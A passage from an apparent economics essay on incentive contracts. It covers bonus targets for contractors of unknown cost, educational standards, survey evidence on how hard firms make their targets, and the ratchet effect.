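| 1.06 | 25.8 | 12.6 | 74.3 | 0 | 74.4 |
| 1.05 | 25.5 | 12.5 | 74.5 | 0 | 74.3 |

With the small bonus, the principal loses every high-cost contractor. With the large bonus, it keeps them but leaves each low-cost contractor a rent of about 12.6. Most of that rent is unavoidable because a low-cost contractor could copy the high-cost contractor's effort of 0.62, earn the same pay and save 20 × 0.62 = 12.4 in costs.

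Let p be the share of low-cost contractors, R the rent each of them gets when the principal also caters for the others, and G the principal's gain from a high-cost contractor. Keeping both kinds is worthwhile if

(1 − p)·G > p·R

With G = 74.4 and R = 12.6, the principal should give up on high-cost contractors only if fewer than about one in seven contractors are high-cost. This cutoff depends heavily on the value of the project. If V were 40 instead of 100, G would be only about 15, and the cutoff would rise to about 45%.

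A principal that keeps both low-cost and high-cost contractors has to be careful about raising the target. If it raised the target from 1.06 to 1.09 and left the bonus at 25.8, every high-cost contractor would stop working.

If the two kinds of contractor are equally common, the best shared target is about 1.05, lower than the principal would set for either kind alone. A harder target needs a larger bonus to keep the high-cost contractor working, and the low-cost contractor also collects that bonus. The principal gains very little from this adjustment, less than 0.1. *Educational Standards and Parental Investment* finds a similar effect in schools, for different reasons. In its model, standards reflect what parents want, and a mixed population can end up with a lower standard than any of its groups would face alone.

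### Offering a choice of contracts

The principal could also offer a menu of two contracts and let the contractor pick. The menu works if each type of contractor prefers the contract meant for it. The principal can consider only such menus because of the revelation principle. If a low-cost contractor would gain by posing as a high-cost one, the principal could relabel the contract that the contractor would get by lying as the low-cost contract, and the contractor would have no reason to lie.

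If the principal offered both of the contracts that suit known types, every contractor would claim to be high-cost, because the high-cost contract pays a larger bonus for a lower target (25.8 for reaching 1.06, compared with 13.2 for reaching 1.09). To get a truthful answer, the principal has to give the low-cost contractor at least as much as it could get by lying.

Suppose 85% of contractors are low-cost, so the principal is only just willing to keep the high-cost ones. The best menu offers a bonus of about 25.2 for reaching 1.06 and about 24.7 for reaching 1.01. Low-cost contractors accept the harder target, while high-cost contractors take the easier one because they would lose money on the harder one. The easier target reduces what a low-cost contractor could gain by lying, and therefore its rent. The menu earns the principal about 0.15 more than the best single contract on a project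 worth 100. With equal numbers of each kind, the gain is less than 0.01 and the menu's two contracts are almost identical.

Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, find the same direction of change in a procurement model. Compared with the case where only effort is hidden, the most efficient types may work closer to the efficient level, or even reach it, while the least efficient fall further below it.

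Sometimes a menu gains the principal nothing. In *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2022) study risk-neutral agents with limited liability who may have any kind of private information about their costs and chances of success. They find that a single contract for everyone is best under a condition that holds, for example, when the only possible outcomes are success and failure. In the solar example, the menu gains a little because the principal measures quality on a continuous scale and can vary the target.

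### The satellite model with unknown types

The main model in the second 2019 satellite paper has a risk-averse agent and a quadratic cost of effort. The paper includes two cases where the agent's type is unknown, with two equally likely possibilities. For each case, Safarkhani and colleagues look for the best pair of contracts.

They allow no penalties, arguing that an organisation may be unable to fine its own engineers and that penalties are uncommon even for outside contractors. A defence department may also want to protect its suppliers from bankruptcy. They also would not expect the theory to fit behaviour if it included penalties, because people treat losses differently from gains.

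In the first case, the task is hard (a = 1.5), noise is low (σ = 0.1), and the cost of full effort is either 0.1 or 0.4 of the project's value. The principal offers both types of agent the same contract, with no fixed payment, a bonus of 0.29 and a target of 1.06. It would offer this same contract to an agent it knew to be high-cost. The principal's payoff is 0.72. The high-cost agent gains nothing, and the low-cost agent has an expected utility of 0.39.

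The 0.39 is a utility, on a scale where a sure payment of the project's whole value has a utility of 1. The scale is curved, so a utility of 0.39 corresponds to a sure payment of about 0.21. By the copying argument, at least 0.20 of that payment is the price of hiring the high-cost agent at the same effort.

If the principal knew the agent's cost, its payoff would be 0.92 with a low-cost agent and 0.72 with a high-cost one, or 0.82 on average. Not knowing the cost therefore lowers its average payoff by a tenth of the project's value.

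In the second case, the cost is known (0.4) and noise is high (σ = 0.4), but the task may be easy (a = 2.5) or hard (a = 1.5). Again there is only one contract, and the principal sets a target of 1.11, as if the task were hard. Its payoff is 0.45, compared with an average of 0.61 if it knew the difficulty. An agent that finds the task easy has a utility of 0.52, equivalent to receiving 0.30 for certain.

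The published utilities confirm that the bonus of 0.08 printed for this contract is a misprint. Even an agent that received 0.08 for certain and did no work would have a utility of only 0.17, so it could not reach 0.52. With the bonus of about 0.53 calculated earlier, an agent with an easy task has a utility of 0.50. (A risk-neutral agent would need about 0.48 to work at full effort.)

Safarkhani and colleagues conclude that the principal must behave as if only the worse type existed. That is nearly right when the types are equally likely, but the best target depends on the odds. On the published payoffs, a principal that set its target only for low-cost agents would earn 0.92 whenever it met one, so it should give up on high-cost agents once more than about 78% of agents are low-cost. When difficulty is unknown, it should give up on the hard case once the chance of an easy task passes about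 58%, which isn't far from the 50% the paper assumes.

The shared contract should also be slightly easier than the one for a known high-cost agent. In a recalculation of the first case, a target of 1.03 with a bonus of 0.27 improves the principal's payoff by about 0.004, which would barely show in a search that reports payoffs to two decimal places.

Safarkhani and colleagues warn that the types do not always end up with the same contract, and that penalties might lead them to choose different ones. But penalties could not remove most of the low-cost agent's rent. As long as the principal hires the high-cost agent at the same effort, a low-cost agent can match that effort and keep the difference in cost.

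### Students who rise to a standard and students who give up

Economists have studied what happens when schools set one target for students of very different abilities. *A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (Costrell, 1994) assumes that employers see only whether a student has a diploma, so no student does more than the diploma requires. Students who meet the standard earn a wage equal to that standard, while the rest make no effort and earn a lower wage, y₀.

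Each student has a highest standard they are willing to meet. Let F(Y) be the share who would rather fail than meet a standard Y, and f(Y) the rate at which this share grows as the standard rises. A policymaker who values a student's income y at h(y) wants to maximize

[1 − F(Y)]·h(Y) + F(Y)·h(y₀)

and the best standard satisfies

[1 − F(Y)]·h′(Y) = f(Y)·[h(Y) − h(y₀)]

The left side is the gain from students who rise to a slightly higher standard, and the right side is the loss from those who were only just willing to meet the old one and now drop to y₀.

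Suppose the highest standards that students will meet are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and y₀ is 0. A policymaker interested only in total income sets the standard at 1/2, and half the students graduate. A more egalitarian policymaker, who values each student's income at its square root, sets it at 1/3. Two-thirds then graduate, but total income is a ninth lower.

Costrell also finds that a standard-setter need not ask for less when students become less willing to work. Suppose 60 students will meet a standard of up to 10, and another 40 will meet one of up to 7. A standard of 7 produces 700 in total because all 100 students meet it, while a standard of 10 produces 600 because only the first group does. If the weaker group will now go only to 5, a standard that keeps them produces just 500. The best standard therefore rises from 7 to 10, and the policymaker gives up on getting the weaker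 group to meet it.

Unlike a school, which doesn't pay its graduates' wages, a principal who delegates a task pays the bonus, and keeping the less able means paying everyone more. The principal should therefore give up on the less able sooner than a school would.

*Incentives and Equity Under Standards-Based Reform* (Betts and Costrell, 2000) describes who gains and who loses if a pass mark rises from a level that 10% of students fail to one that 20% would fail if nobody changed their behaviour. Students just short of the new mark work harder, because a little more effort now earns them a pass. Students who had only just been passing may give up. Some students in between carry on as before and learn just as much, but now fail. Those at the very bottom would have failed anyway.

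The same division applies to contractors. A principal that raises its target gets more from those a little below the new level but may lose those who could barely reach the old one, so it needs to know how many contractors are near each level, not just their average ability.

Evidence on how students react is thin. Costrell mentions a 1992 study in which Jonathan Jacobson looked at US states that introduced minimum-competency tests for graduation. Performance rose among the bottom fifth of students and fell among the middle three-fifths. Costrell thinks the decline was mostly among college-bound students, whom the model leaves out. The pattern resembles the mixed effect of easy thresholds in the grid-counting experiment. But a minimum-competency test is a low standard, so the study can't show how many students a demanding one would discourage.

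Higher standards can also help people who fail them. Betts and Costrell point out that employers judge people without a diploma partly by the average quality of the group. When a higher pass mark moves some better students into that group, its average rises, and its wages may too. *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings* (1998) builds on this kind of effect to show that higher standards can raise the earnings of both the most and the least able. An egalitarian planner may therefore want a higher standard than a planner who maximizes income, which is the opposite of Costrell's result. Which result is right depends on how much employers infer from the diploma. The effect would matter for contractors only if later customers could see who had missed a target.

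### A requirement or a score for an agent who knows more

In the model of Vermillion and Malak, a principal that doesn't know an agent's ability can gain more by setting a requirement than by paying according to a score. This can hold even though a score might lead able agents to deliver more, and a requirement limits how much the principal can learn from the agent.

Suppose, for example, that each unit of quality is worth 20 to the principal, with no threshold, and noise is too small to matter. Full effort (a = 2) again costs 20 for half the contractors and 40 for the rest, but costs now rise with the square of effort. The best commission is 10 per unit. Low-cost contractors then deliver a quality of 1.0 and high-cost ones 0.5, and the principal gains 7.5 on average. If the principal instead pays a bonus of 10 for reaching a target of 1.0, both kinds deliver 1.0 and the principal gains 10.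 The target does better because the contractor earns nothing for the early, cheap part of the work unless it also does the later, expensive part.

Vermillion and Malak conclude that whether fixed requirements or a score works better may depend on the context. A score probably works better when a task has several dimensions. For example, suppose only the agent knows that making a car transmission slightly more efficient would make it wear out much sooner. Fixed requirements for efficiency and lifespan may then force a bad compromise that the agent could avoid with a score.

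How much agents differ also matters. Costrell compares a pass/fail diploma with full information, where employers can see exactly what each student has achieved, much as they could with a score. If students are nearly alike, pass/fail produces more learning, because the standard-setter can push them to do more than they would choose to. With more realistic differences between students, full information produces more learning, because a single standard is too low for some and too high for others, whereas under full information each student gains from working a little harder.

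### When the requirement may move

The principal may also be unsure of its own requirement. Bordley and Keisler (2019), in *Managing Systems Engineering Projects with Uncertain Requirements*, suggest treating a requirement that may change as one more uncertain step in the project. If the requirement has a variance of v and is independent of the outcome, the gap between quality and requirement has a standard deviation of

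√(σ² + v)

and the principal needs a safety margin based on this larger figure.

The agent's margin doesn't change, because the contract fixes its target in advance. A principal whose agent has effort to spare should therefore raise the target. In the first solar example, with only low-cost contractors, suppose the requirement averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise in the outcome. The best target then rises from 1.09 to 1.18. If the same total uncertainty came entirely from noise in the outcome, the best target would rise only to 1.13, because the agent would also widen its own margin.

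An agent at its capacity limit can't supply a wider margin. The best target to set for it depends on its capacity and σ, so a shifting requirement makes the project less reliable but doesn't change the best target.

Bordley and Keisler describe a case from the launch of a Direct TV satellite. The official weight limit was what a rocket from Cape Canaveral could carry into the right orbit, but that weight would change greatly in a hurricane. The systems engineer gave the design team a stricter limit. A hurricane arrived on launch day, and the launch succeeded. One launch can't show that such margins are worthwhile in general, and if the weather had been good, the satellite would have been lighter than necessary.

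A principal can also reduce the uncertainty, for example by consulting the customer more often during the work. In Bordley and Keisler's simulations, allowing for the uncertainty in advance is sometimes almost as valuable as removing it. They also find that the more uncertain the requirement is compared with the outcome, the less the principal gains by making the outcome more predictable.

The target could instead change with the requirement, so that the agent shares the uncertainty. In the solar example, a risk-neutral agent would accept this for the same average pay, but a risk-averse one would want extra pay for the risk of a change it can't control.

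## How difficult firms make their targets

Researchers who study real targets seldom know what the firm needed. They usually see how often people reach a target, or they ask managers how likely they are to reach theirs. Both measures estimate Φ(z_A), the agent's chance of earning the bonus. The gap between the target and the requirement is σ(z_P − z_A), so it also depends on how often the project succeeds, which the data rarely include.

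In earlier sections, the solar-cell contractor with effort to spare has a target of 1.09, above the requirement, and earns its bonus 97% of the time. The contractor at its capacity limit, with σ = 0.2, has a target of 0.92, below the requirement, and earns its bonus 92% of the time. Anyone who saw only the bonus payments would conclude that the two principals set their targets in much the same way.

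Many business targets have no sharp requirement behind them. A company that budgets for a profit of $10 million still benefits from making $9 million, and benefits more from making $11 million. The data can show how such a target compares with expected performance, and whether targets get easier or harder as uncertainty changes. If good and bad luck are equally likely, a target that people reach more than half the time is below their average performance.

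How difficult a target seems also depends on when managers are asked. In *Target Setting*, Ai, Baloria and colleagues (2024) used World Bank interviews with 10,253 manufacturers in 85 countries. Only 8% had missed their production targets. A quarter had reached them with some effort or less, a third with normal effort, and another third with more than normal effort. Managers gave these answers once they knew the outcome, when good luck can make a hard target look easy. Asking for a forecast at the start of the year avoids that problem but relies on the manager's judgment.

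### How often people reach their targets

Merchant and Manzoni, in *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers* (1989), studied 54 profit centres of 12 corporations and found that most budgets were achievable in eight or nine years out of ten. Accounting textbooks of the 1980s mostly advised firms to motivate managers with harder budgets, which they would achieve less than half the time.

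Later studies give a wider range. *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of executives at 666 companies and business units during the 2009 recession. *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty* (Kim, Matějka and Park, 2023) covers the earnings targets that 630 large US companies disclosed for their chief executives between 2006 and 2014. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* (Artz, Böke and colleagues, 2025) follows 511 employees of a European clothing retailer.

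| Study | Target | Share reached | Chance managers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant and Manzoni | Annual budgets of profit centres | | 80–90% |
| Indjejikian and colleagues | Annual earnings | 46% (2008) | 49% (2009) |
| Matějka and Ray | Annual financial targets | 61% (2010 and 2012, earnings only) | 69% (2011 and 2013) |
| Kim and colleagues | Chief executives' annual earnings | 63% | |
| Artz and colleagues | Monthly sales of shop staff | 43% | |
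| Ai and colleagues | Production | 92% | |

Except in the recession and the clothing shops, people reach their targets more often than not. *Beating the Target* (Kim and Yang, 2010) also found that S&P 500 companies consistently set low targets for earnings per share. But some targets are much harder than others. In the survey by Matějka and Ray, the middle half of respondents put their chance of reaching their financial targets between 50% and 90%.

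### Why most targets are within reach

When noise is small, even the cheapest contract in the bonus model has a high success rate, but that doesn't mean the agent's job is easy.

The managers in Merchant and Manzoni's study likewise insisted that their budgets were still a considerable challenge. They also mentioned benefits that the model leaves out, such as better planning of resources and more reliable reports from the corporation. Suppose a corporation has five profit centres, and luck affects each one independently. If each has an even chance of meeting its budget, all five do so in only 3% of years, compared with 59% if each has a 90% chance. A head office that has already committed money based on those budgets will prefer the easier ones.

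Fairness and office politics also affect how difficult targets are. Bol, Keune and colleagues (2010), in *Supervisor Discretion in Target Setting*, studied a postal service whose headquarters set the total sales target and left supervisors to divide it among the stores. Supervisors used this freedom to make up for unfairness, even from a part of the system they did not control. They also gave easier targets to relatively high-ranking store managers, which the researchers attribute to a wish to avoid confrontation.

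Top executives may have influence over their own targets. Kim and colleagues found that targets were easier at companies whose rules protected the chief executive from removal by shareholders. An easy target is a less visible way to raise pay than a higher salary. Such a target reflects the agent's power, so it is weak evidence of what would be best for the principal.

### Keeping managers and motivating them

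An easy target also helps to keep a manager who could earn more elsewhere. Matějka and Ray built their model around this double role. As described earlier, a firm can get the same effort with a target some distance below the manager's expected performance or the same distance above it. The full model has several targets, each weighted by its share of the total bonus. In the notation used here, effort towards a target stays the same if its weight times φ(z_A) does.

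Suppose the weight on an earnings target rises from 50% to 100%, and the firm wants the manager's effort towards it to stay the same. The firm can then halve φ(z_A), say from 0.35 to 0.175. If the target is below expected performance, the firm lowers it, and the manager's chance of success rises from 70% to 90%. If the target is above expected performance, the firm raises it, and the chance falls from 30% to 10%.

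A firm that worries about losing managers chooses easy targets because managers then earn more on average. Targets with more weight should therefore be easier in such firms and harder in firms without that worry.

*Balancing difficulty of performance targets* tests this prediction on 877 survey respondents, mainly financial executives in small and medium-sized private companies. The 2014 version, with 1,217 respondents, reports effect sizes. When retention was a high priority, the expected chance of success was 71% with a 50% weight on financial targets and 84% with a 100% weight. When retention was a low priority, the chances at those weights were 71% and 64%.

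The increase fits the model fairly well, but the decrease fits only in direction. The model predicts that firms without retention worries set targets that managers have less than an even chance of reaching, but managers in these firms put their chance at 64%. They may have been too optimistic. If they weren't, most of their targets were also below expected performance, and something else must explain the decrease. The correlation between weight and expected success was also weaker in these firms, at −0.09, compared with 0.18 where retention mattered more.

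Other evidence points to retention. Kim and colleagues found that companies with headquarters far from others in their industry set easier targets, and such companies may have more trouble replacing a chief executive. The recession survey also fits, because the expected chance of reaching an earnings target was only 49% when managers had few other jobs to go to. However, a recession can also lower that chance by making a budget out of date before the year begins.

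Some firms may want part of their staff to leave. The clothing retailer gave everyone in a store the same monthly target, adjusted only for contracted hours, although its best salespeople sold several times as much as its worst. Employees who reached the target earned a bonus of about 10% of salary. Local law and custom kept the retailer from dismissing people for poor sales. Artz and colleagues found that employees who repeatedly missed their targets were more likely to quit. A hard target can therefore raise the average ability of the staff even if it makes nobody work harder, as long as the firm can replace those who leave.

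### What challenging targets do to results

The retailer's daily sales records also provide a test of Holmström's point that people with a monthly quota work hard near the end of the month only if the quota is still close. In the bonus model, this happens because σ measures only the luck still to come, so it shrinks as the month goes on. As it shrinks, extra effort changes the chance of success more for an employee close to the target and less for one far from it.

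Artz and colleagues used each employee's sales so far in the month to estimate the chance of reaching the target, and counted a target as challenging but achievable if that chance was between 10% and 90%. The share of targets that met this definition fell from 65% when 30% of the month had passed to 23% when 90% had passed. The effect of such a target on later sales almost doubled between the 30% and 60% points of the month, and doubled again by the 90% point.

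Hard workers may end up near their targets more often, so close calls don't happen at random. The weather helped to separate cause from effect, because more shoppers came in bad weather than in good. Being near a target had a stronger effect on later sales when the weather had changed an employee's chances, especially when bad weather had made a nearly hopeless target achievable again. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people work hardest for moderately difficult targets. It also suggests that the retailer could get more effort by resetting targets during the month, if employees didn't come to expect it.

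Kim and colleagues estimate that missing the target lowers a chief executive's cash pay in the same year by $714,000, about 29% of the average. Companies with harder targets had higher earnings than expected in the same year, but lower earnings and share returns in the next. Some of the extra profit therefore seems to have come from the following year, for example through delayed spending. A principal who raises a target to get a wider safety margin should check whether the agent is improving the current result by making later ones worse.

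### Do firms ease targets when uncertainty is high?

How difficult a firm's targets look depends on how one measures difficulty. In the solar-cell example, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the best target from 1.09 to 1.37. Expected quality rises more, so its distance above the target grows from 0.18 to 0.49, but the contractor's chance of earning the bonus falls from 97% to 89%. The target therefore looks easier when judged by that distance and harder when judged by the chance of a bonus, so two studies of the same firm could reach opposite conclusions.

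The two measures of difficulty, distance and chance, also conflict for the contractor at its limit, although its target falls as noise grows. We can't tell from either measure whether a firm's target is above or below its requirement.

Evidence from the postal service supports the idea that firms ease targets under uncertainty. Bol and colleagues found that supervisors gave easier targets to stores with more store-specific risk, such as those with more variable mail volumes. The study's explanation is that easier targets limit the risk managers bear. But headquarters had fixed the total, so an easier target for one store meant a harder one for another. The supervisors were shifting difficulty from risky stores to safe ones, which doesn't show that the organisation as a whole would ask for less in an uncertain year.

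The evidence from chief executives concerns whole companies. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty as the amount by which a new target exceeded what past results, analysts' forecasts and similar information would predict. Targets were easier by this measure when the stock market as a whole had been more volatile. The researchers attribute this to the extra pay that executives need for bearing risk, and to the advantage executives gain from knowing more than the board.

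A company's own risk, measured by how much its share price moved, had no clear effect. Neither explanation easily accounts for this, since a chief executive bears that risk too, and an outside board may find it especially hard to judge. Market volatility also changes for every company at once, so it may reflect other things that happened in the same years.

In the 2011 and 2013 surveys that Matějka and Ray used, managers who thought that financial measures poorly reflected their overall performance rated themselves less likely to reach their financial targets. This contradicts the idea that firms make up for noise with easier targets. It agrees with the bonus model, in which the chance of success falls as noise grows, although a measure can also reflect performance poorly for reasons other than luck.

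Indjejikian and colleagues found that during the recession, firms lowered their earnings targets for 2009 by an average of only 0.8% of sales, after missing their 2008 targets by an average of 2.8%. Many firms refused to set a target below zero. Of the 666 companies and business units, 93 aimed for a profit between zero and 1% of sales, including 38 that aimed for exactly zero, while only 19 aimed for a loss of up to 2%. Managers with a target of zero estimated a 31% chance of reaching it, compared with 52% for those whose target was a profit.

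Avoiding a loss is one of the few targets that an outsider can guess is close to a requirement. These firms kept the target at zero profit even when they probably expected a loss. *Bonus points* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2010) explains that under such a plan, a finance chief earns no bonus if the company reports a loss. Shareholders might object to bonuses in a year of losses, just as whoever approves a contractor's bonus might object to paying one for a failed project. Such objections can keep a firm from setting the target below the requirement, even when a lower target would motivate better.

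Firms can also deal with uncertainty without changing the target. Many bonus plans start paying at a threshold below the target and reach their maximum payout at a level above it. FW Cook's *Getting Goal Setting Right* (2023) reports that companies had widened this range somewhat, partly because of volatile markets. A wider range makes pay rise more gradually around the target, as Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Salas-Fumás predicted for more volatile results. In another consultancy's survey, Pearl Meyer's *Boards are maximizing flexibility in next year's comp plans*, nearly 40% of respondents had taken steps of this kind, including waiting longer to set their goals.

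A firm can also allow for unforeseen events after the year ends. Hyun, Matějka and colleagues, in *Performance Targets and Ex Post Incentive Plan Adjustments*, describe three ways to do this: judging the manager's performance subjectively, changing the weights for the next year, and changing the next year's targets. A researcher who looks only at the original target will miss these adjustments.

### The ratchet effect

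If a good result this year leads a firm to set a harder target for next year, people have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Kim and colleagues estimate that, other things equal, a company raises its chief executive's next earnings target by about 78 cents when earnings beat the current target by a dollar, but lowers it by only about 50 cents when earnings fall short by a dollar.

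Such revisions can lead a contractor to idle for a year to get an easy target. Suppose the contractor with a bonus of 20 is hired for two years, with σ = 0.1 and a first target of 1. If the target stays at 1, the contractor expects a net gain of 7.5 a year, or 15 in all. Now suppose the second target moves up or down from the first by 78% of the difference between the first year's quality and the first target. If the contractor works in both years, it expects only 13.6. If it does nothing in the first year, the target drops to about 0.22, and the contractor expects 15.3 from the second year alone.

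If the target falls by only 50% of a shortfall, idling brings just 12.5, so the contractor works in both years. Making targets slower to fall than to rise, as the companies in the study did, can protect the principal from the worst form of the ratchet effect. A milder form remains, in which the contractor aims for an expected quality of 1.17 in the first year instead of 1.20.

Indjejikian and colleagues found that firms with above-average profitability lowered their targets after a miss but rarely raised them after a success, while less profitable firms raised targets after a success and seldom lowered them by much after a miss. In the recession survey, managers at the more profitable firms who had reached their 2008 target typically gave themselves a 70% chance of reaching their 2009 target, compared with 50% for those who had missed. Good results at these firms were therefore followed by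 easier targets, which gives managers a reason to do well.

A target can rise without becoming harder to meet. Suppose an improvement raises expected profit by a dollar both this year and next, and the firm raises next year's target by 78 cents. The manager can then expect to do 22 cents better against the target than before. If this year's extra dollar came from luck that won't return, the same increase leaves the manager 78 cents worse off against the target. Researchers testing for a ratchet effect therefore need to know whether the target became harder to meet, as well as how much it rose.

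*The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) uses nine annual surveys of managers, from 2011 to 2019, to study how firms revise targets. It shows that the tests in earlier studies can find a ratchet effect where none exists. In the survey data, targets rose after good results, but managers thought the new targets were easier to reach than the old ones. This pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where the firm could make credible long-term commitments. On this evidence, the paper rejects the idea that target revisions discourage senior managers.

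The test relies on what managers believe, and success may make them more confident. A target would then seem easier even if its real difficulty had not changed. But the incentive to work hard depends on managers' beliefs, as long as they expect a good year to make the next target feel easier.

Chief executives do show some signs of holding back. Kim and colleagues found that an unusually good third quarter often preceded an unusually poor fourth, especially when the annual target was moderately difficult. Executives may have wanted to avoid a higher target the next year. But executives who have almost secured their bonus also have less reason to keep pushing, regardless of the next target, so the pattern is consistent with either motive.

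The ratchet effect appears more clearly elsewhere. *The Effect of Information Asymmetry and Participative Target Setting on Target Ratcheting* finds it in Korean state-owned enterprises, where it was stronger when targets followed past results more closely. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, reports laboratory experiments in which workers held back a good deal when they had only one possible employer, but hardly at all once there was competition in the labour market. An employer that punishes good work with harder targets will lose its best workers if they can go elsewhere. A solar-cell contractor with only one possible customer therefore has more reason to hold back a good design until the next contract than one that could sell to several satellite builders.
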